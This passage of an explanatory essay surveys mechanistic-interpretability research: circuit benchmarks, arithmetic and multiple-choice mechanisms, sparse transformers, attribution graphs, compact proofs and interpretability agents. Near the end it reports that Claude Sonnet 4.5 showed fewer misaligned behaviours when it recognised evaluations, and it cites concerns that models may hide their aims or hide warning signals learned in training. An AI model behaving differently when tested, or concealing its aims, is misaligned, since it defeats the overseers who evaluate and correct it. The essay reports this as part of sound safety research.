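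Patching every connection individually is slow but should be more accurate than estimating the effects, yet even its score worsened from 0.02 on GPT-2 small to 0.49 on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they had to use fewer examples. EAP-IG scored about 0.01 on Qwen, so the problem lies with particular methods. Still, researchers who chose a method by its results on GPT-2 small could have picked one that hardly works on Qwen.

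### Arithmetic in language models

The modular-addition network has the most complete explanation of the four cases, so it would be useful to know how much of its algorithm appears in language models. Ordinary addition, however, requires more than modular addition. Adding 17 and 25 digit by digit gives 2 as the last digit, because 7 + 5 is 12, and leaves a 1 to carry. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, but a network that used rotations only for that digit would need some other way to tell 42 from 32.

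Rotations could also compute the whole sum. Two whole numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so adding them modulo 199 gives the same result as ordinary addition. A language model could therefore use the algorithm from the grokked network without representing a carry.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether models use the digit-by-digit method. They searched the residual stream for features that represent the carry, and then patched those features from one sum into another. For example:

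1. The model processes 17 + 25, where the carry is 1.
2. It also processes 30 + 47, where the carry is 0.
3. The researchers insert the supposed carry features from 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25.
4. If the features really represent the carry, the model should now answer 32.

At the best layer, the intervention produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma-2 2B. The same approach worked better on science questions, where features for the position of the right option produced the predicted answer 84% of the time in Llama and 88% in Gemma.

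This result counts against a simple version of the digit-by-digit account, in which the model stores the carry in one place and later adds it to the tens. It doesn't rule out a carry altogether, because the researchers looked at only a few positions in the prompt, and a model could spread the information across several positions.

It also doesn't show what the models do instead. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues propose that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a phrase researchers have also used for Othello-GPT. Many narrow rules could produce the right answer without a separate carry, but so could rotations of the whole number. To determine which a model uses, researchers need evidence about how it represents numbers and what its neurons do with them. Nanda and colleagues got this evidence for the grokked network from Fourier transforms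 of its weights and activations.

The benchmark's best circuit-finding methods score 0.00 on arithmetic in Llama, so researchers can locate the connections that matter about as well as for any task in the table. But the most natural hypothesis about what those connections compute correctly predicts the effect of an intervention only 65% of the time. The two results measure different things, but they suggest that explaining what the connections compute is much harder than locating them.

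Arithmetic seems to rely on some components of its own. Li and Subramani compared the circuits for pairs of tasks, separating the components that both tasks used from those that only one used. For most tasks, the components found in only one circuit weren't specific to that task. But removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. Addition may therefore be a good place to look for a separate mechanism, although this result doesn't show what the mechanism is.

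Any explanation would also have to cover Llama-3.1 8B's mistakes. The model gets 96% of the benchmark's additions and 88% of the subtractions right, while the grokked network gets everything right. Mueller and colleagues excluded wrong answers from the carry experiment. The IOI circuit showed that an account that works on correct answers can miss the causes of errors.

### Multiple choice, from Chinchilla to the benchmark

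In an early test of whether circuit analysis works on very large models, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla is a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. Venkatesh describes the evidence as mixed because the standard techniques worked on Chinchilla, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represent.

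Some components in larger models resemble those in smaller ones. Merullo and colleagues took the term "content gatherer" from the Chinchilla study because the heads they found in GPT-2 medium play a similar role. This suggests that the same type of component can recur in models of very different sizes, although heads with similar roles may compute differently.

In their 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues studied multiple choice again, with smaller models and a more precise hypothesis. They proposed that a model first represents the position of the right option (for example, fourth) and then retrieves the letter next to it. They tested this by patching in features from a second question with a different right position and different letters. The model should then give the letter at the new position in the original question if the features represent a position, or the right letter from the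 second question if they represent the answer itself.

On the easier science questions, features for the letter produced the predicted answer at least 99% of the time at the best layer, compared with 84 to 88% for features for the position. The two-step account therefore describes the end of the process well in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

But the account treats the step from the question to the position of the answer as a lookup table, so it doesn't explain how the model knows which option is true. This is a small omission for a question such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", but for a science question it leaves out the knowledge and reasoning that the question is supposed to test.

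The circuit scores also get worse on these tasks. Llama's best score is 0.09 on the simple questions about colours, 0.11 on the easier science questions and 0.18 on the harder ones, compared with 0.01 on IOI. This could be because the mechanisms are more spread out, or because the model uses different mechanisms for different questions and a single circuit can't represent them all. The model also answers 79% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 93% of the easier ones.

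### Whether the classic tasks were too easy

These results bear on the common objection that researchers in the classic studies chose tasks that were easy to explain. Some call this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wang and colleagues say they chose IOI partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Modular addition has a neat mathematical solution, and Othello has exact rules that researchers can compare with the network's activations.

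Easy tasks could mislead researchers by making models look more orderly than they usually are. If much of what a language model does depends on memorised phrases and loose statistical associations, a search for algorithms will miss it. Easy tasks may also not involve the abilities that make larger models interesting. Larger models are no better at IOI, for example. When Mueller and colleagues let the models write the next word freely, GPT-2 small gave the right name 92% of the time and Llama-3.1 8B only 71%. On the harder science questions, GPT-2 small scored 3% and Llama 79%, so researchers can't use GPT-2 small to find the mechanism for answering them.

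Wang and colleagues compare their work to the study of model organisms in biology. Biologists learn about animals in general by studying a few species, such as fruit flies, in detail. Similarly, a thorough account of one behaviour in one small model could reveal things worth looking for elsewhere.

The claim that small-model mechanisms recur in larger models has held up fairly well for components. Researchers found copy suppression and self-repair in GPT-2 small and then in other models. Name movers and S-inhibition heads appear in GPT-2 medium and throughout the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues analyzed. The best example is probably Merullo and colleagues' coloured-objects experiment, in which they used an account of a small model to predict how a larger one would respond on a different task.

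The objection is stronger for complete explanations. The benchmark scores are best on IOI and arithmetic, which Mueller and colleagues included because they were already well studied. Scores are worse on the multiple-choice tasks, which they chose because those had not been well studied. They also warn that researchers who keep returning to the same tasks may improve their methods only on a narrow set of examples. Methods can also fail to carry over to a different model, as with the path-based search that scored well on GPT-2 small and badly on Qwen.

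The analogy with biology is also imperfect because separately trained language models have no common ancestor. Findings about fruit flies often apply to other animals because the species inherited the same genes. Language models' similar architectures and training text could lead them to similar solutions, but networks trained on modular addition show that a small change in design can lead to a different algorithm. Tigges and colleagues expect that tasks too difficult for small models may allow a wider range of solutions. If so, the similarity they found between IOI circuits would be a poor guide to how large models perform those tasks.

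## Methods that aim at fuller explanations

The classic circuits are incomplete partly because one head or neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, which makes even a short list of components hard to explain. Later researchers have tried training simpler networks, tracing smaller units, turning explanations into proofs, and using language models to interpret networks. None of these methods has yet produced a complete account of a behaviour in an ordinary language model, but some have gone well beyond the IOI circuit in particular respects.

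### Training a network to have simple circuits

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes transformers that OpenAI researchers trained on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

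The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer. Each part of these circuits is a single neuron or a single channel (an entry in a head's query, key or value vector, or in the residual stream), and each connection is one nonzero weight. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, the smallest unit is a whole head with 64 channels. The sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

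To test a circuit, the researchers fixed everything outside it at its average over the general training data. This removes more information than averaging over sentences from the same template, as Wang and colleagues did.

The researchers then worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

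Another circuit keeps track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head finds that name and copies the type. The two heads are arranged as in induction, though the researchers are less sure of the details here.

The third circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. But the average also depends on the number of tokens. If each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, which is less than a flat list's 0.1 after 10 tokens.

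The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it does. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also makes it close a flat list with two brackets, as the circuit predicts. These confirmed predictions are probably better evidence than the ablation scores. The IOI circuit missed most of GPT-2 small's errors, whereas this one helped researchers find errors in the full model. Long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability.

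The bracket diagram is simpler than the network, however, because the researchers removed parts that looked redundant and rescaled others to compensate. In one case, they replaced a layer's output on one channel with a multiple of an earlier layer's. This raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting the output, so the output was mostly but not entirely redundant.

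The circuits also fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing. Values that the explanation treats as equivalent are interchangeable in only some of the tasks. In early results, the circuits did much worse when the supposedly irrelevant parts varied as they do on general text than when those parts were fixed at their averages.

The researchers argue that the gap is not a serious problem, because unnatural average values should usually hurt a circuit's score rather than inflate it. They also checked that deleting the circuit ruins the model's performance. But fixing a part outside the circuit at its average stops it from interfering with the circuit. In the real model that part keeps varying, and a complete explanation would have to show why the variation does no harm.

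A bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. To try to get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. These results show that the sparse model can help to control the dense one, but not that the two compute the answer in the same way.

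### Tracing smaller units in ordinary models

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, apply to existing models. The researchers train a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they then approximate the remaining non-linear steps as linear. This lets them calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

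Arora and colleagues point out that learned features reproduce the original model imperfectly, which leaves error terms in the circuit that nobody can interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* adds that attribution graphs don't fully explain why heads attend where they do. The general connections between features are also noisy, so researchers get clean circuits only for one prompt at a time.

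The attention problem would be serious for a task like IOI, because a graph that took the attention pattern as given would show "Mary" reaching the output but not how the S-inhibition heads help select that name.

Arora and colleagues avoid the error terms by using the model's own neurons, which many researchers had assumed were too tangled for this. But some earlier comparisons had measured the combined output of an MLP layer instead of its neurons' activations. Using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features.

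Their main test was subject–verb agreement, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". On sentences held out from the search, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful. They were also nearly perfectly complete in a weaker sense, which is tested by removing the whole circuit at once. But the circuits consist only of MLP neurons, so the attention heads stay in place.

The connections are also much less compact than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. A person can read through a list of 200 neurons, but a diagram of how they interact would be too large to read.

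They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that Anthropic's researchers had found in a different model using learned features, which suggests that the intermediate steps aren't an artifact of either method.

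Arora and colleagues then strengthened or weakened each group. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

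This is good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step, but it is far from a complete account. The explanation leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and some of the labels fit only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that reasonably comprehensive circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

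### Turning an explanation into a proof

Faithfulness scores apply only to the prompts that researchers tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of how a model works to prove a minimum accuracy over every possible input, and better explanations allow shorter proofs.

Researchers trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 52 gets roughly 12 times as much attention as 50.

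The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and requires no explanation of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters and that the network consists of separate paths, so the proof needs to check only combinations of up to three different numbers. Even shorter proofs replace some of the weights with a simple pattern plus a remainder. The table shows four of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. The last column estimates how much of the network's behaviour each proof still has to check without an explanation.

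| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check up to three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |

The first step cuts the computation the proof needs by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The next cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The network's actual accuracy stays the same throughout, so these drops reflect what the proof can't establish about the network.

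Gross and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "compounding structureless errors". Once they have described the main patterns in the weights, small irregularities remain that look like noise. Researchers can replace these with typical values in an ablation, but in a proof they have to assume that the irregularities combine in the worst possible way.

Suppose a network has ten small errors, each of which raises or lowers the right answer's lead by 0.1. If the signs are random, the errors usually total around 0.3 in size. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will nearly always be correct. But the errors could total 1.0 in the worst case, and a proof must rule out that case to guarantee the answer. The problem grows as errors pass through more components. Yip and colleagues' loose guarantee for the modular-addition MLP has a similar cause.

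*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing explanations from any other method, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. But the standard may be too strict for judging whether an explanation is useful. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy stayed the same to within 0.01 percentage points. Most people would call that part irrelevant without a proof. A proof, however, has to account for everything the explanation leaves out, which is already difficult in a network with one attention head.

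### Using language models as interpreters

The proofs, like most of the other results so far, depend on people working out what the components do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this job to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. The model received a list of components that earlier researchers had found, proposed several hypotheses about each one, and chose experiments to test them. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts. It then sorted the components into groups with similar functions.

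Haklay and colleagues tested this agent on six published circuits, including 18 heads from the IOI circuit (apparently all except the backup heads). They used a second language model, GPT-5, to judge whether the agent's descriptions matched those of the human researchers. The descriptions matched fairly well, but usually not perfectly. Although the agent made about 14 tool calls per component, it did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once.

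The scores are hard to interpret because Claude already knew at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the head types with their layer and head numbers, though it named five duplicate-token heads where the published circuit has three. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task. On another task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments.

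To find out how much memory mattered, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. Claude was therefore using the evidence to some extent. But it may still have needed its memory of the circuit to make sense of that evidence, so the test doesn't measure how well it would do on an unfamiliar circuit. Unpublished circuits would be a better test.

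The human explanations are also an unreliable standard for scoring the agent. Tigges and colleagues had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The head might still behave as described on IOI sentences, but then the label should be limited to those sentences. An agent that described this head more accurately than the published paper would receive a lower score.

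As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues tested whether heads in the same group are interchangeable. They swapped two heads' query and key weights, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and then did the same with the value and output weights. The distance between the heads is

distance = ½ (change from swapping queries and keys + change from swapping values and outputs)

They then scored each grouping, on a scale from −1 to 1, by whether heads are closer to their own group than to the others.

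| Task | Random groups | Human experts | Agent, average | One-go system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups score clearly higher than random ones, which gives modest independent support to the published circuits. But their scores are still low, so heads with the same label are often poor substitutes for one another. Like faithfulness scores, the measure does not use the labels, so it can help researchers choose between groupings but not check what each group does.

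### Whether full understanding is the right goal

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had claimed in his modular-addition study to have completely reverse-engineered one small network. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that researchers should instead measure their progress on concrete tasks connected to AI safety.

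One reason is that the team was disappointed by progress towards full understanding. Learned features leave a significant error that seems likely to persist, self-repair makes ablation experiments hard to interpret, and networks designed to be interpretable still need too much compute at the scale of the most capable models. Most existing techniques also work poorly on behaviour that involves long chains of reasoning or tool use.

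Another reason is that partial understanding has been useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, a method that worked at least as well as more elaborate ones based on learned features.

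Google DeepMind's team also thinks that technical scores can mislead researchers about their progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and the field steadily reduced their approximation error, but the practical benefit of this was unclear. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on the learned features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

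Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarises him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team's own, milder statement is that ambitious work could still succeed and should continue as one bet among several, but that most additional researchers would do more good elsewhere.

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to using a debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions that a programmer would struggle to find from a program's output. Full understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be hiding its aims. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ from current ones, and thinks a method is more likely to keep working, or at least to fail with warning, if people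 know why it works.

He disagrees that ambitious work lacks good measures of progress. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have plenty of room to improve by passing gradually harder ones. His main example is that his team can explain behaviours roughly as complex as IOI with about half a dozen channels and neurons, instead of over two dozen whole heads. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models to be interpretable, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one.

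One commenter replying to Gao argues that full understanding is probably impossible because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. The commenter also asks why the aim should be called ambitious if it is only to have better evidence than other methods provide. Another commenter replies that simpler methods may ultimately achieve less, because training an AI system against a warning signal can teach it to hide the signal.

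The pragmatic approach has its own problem with incentives. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, yet have to compete with them on the same tasks. Research that improves understanding without outperforming those methods may disappear. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that its approach might miss some breakthroughs, and reports that team members disagree about how much undirected research to support.

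Newer results haven't settled the argument. In 2026, Arora and colleagues changed Llama's answers while most of the circuit remained unexplained, which supports the view that partial understanding can be useful. The bracket-counting circuit better supports Gao's view, because a detailed account of a small network led to a way of fooling dense ones. Google DeepMind's team lists such handcrafted adversarial examples among its tests of understanding.

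However, the team doesn't consider toy models or GPT-2 small reliably useful settings, because these models may have quirks that large models don't share. The dense models in the bracket experiment were only about as capable as the sparse one, so the experiment doesn't rule out this problem. A stronger test would be to use a circuit from a small, readable model to predict a previously unknown failure in a much larger one.
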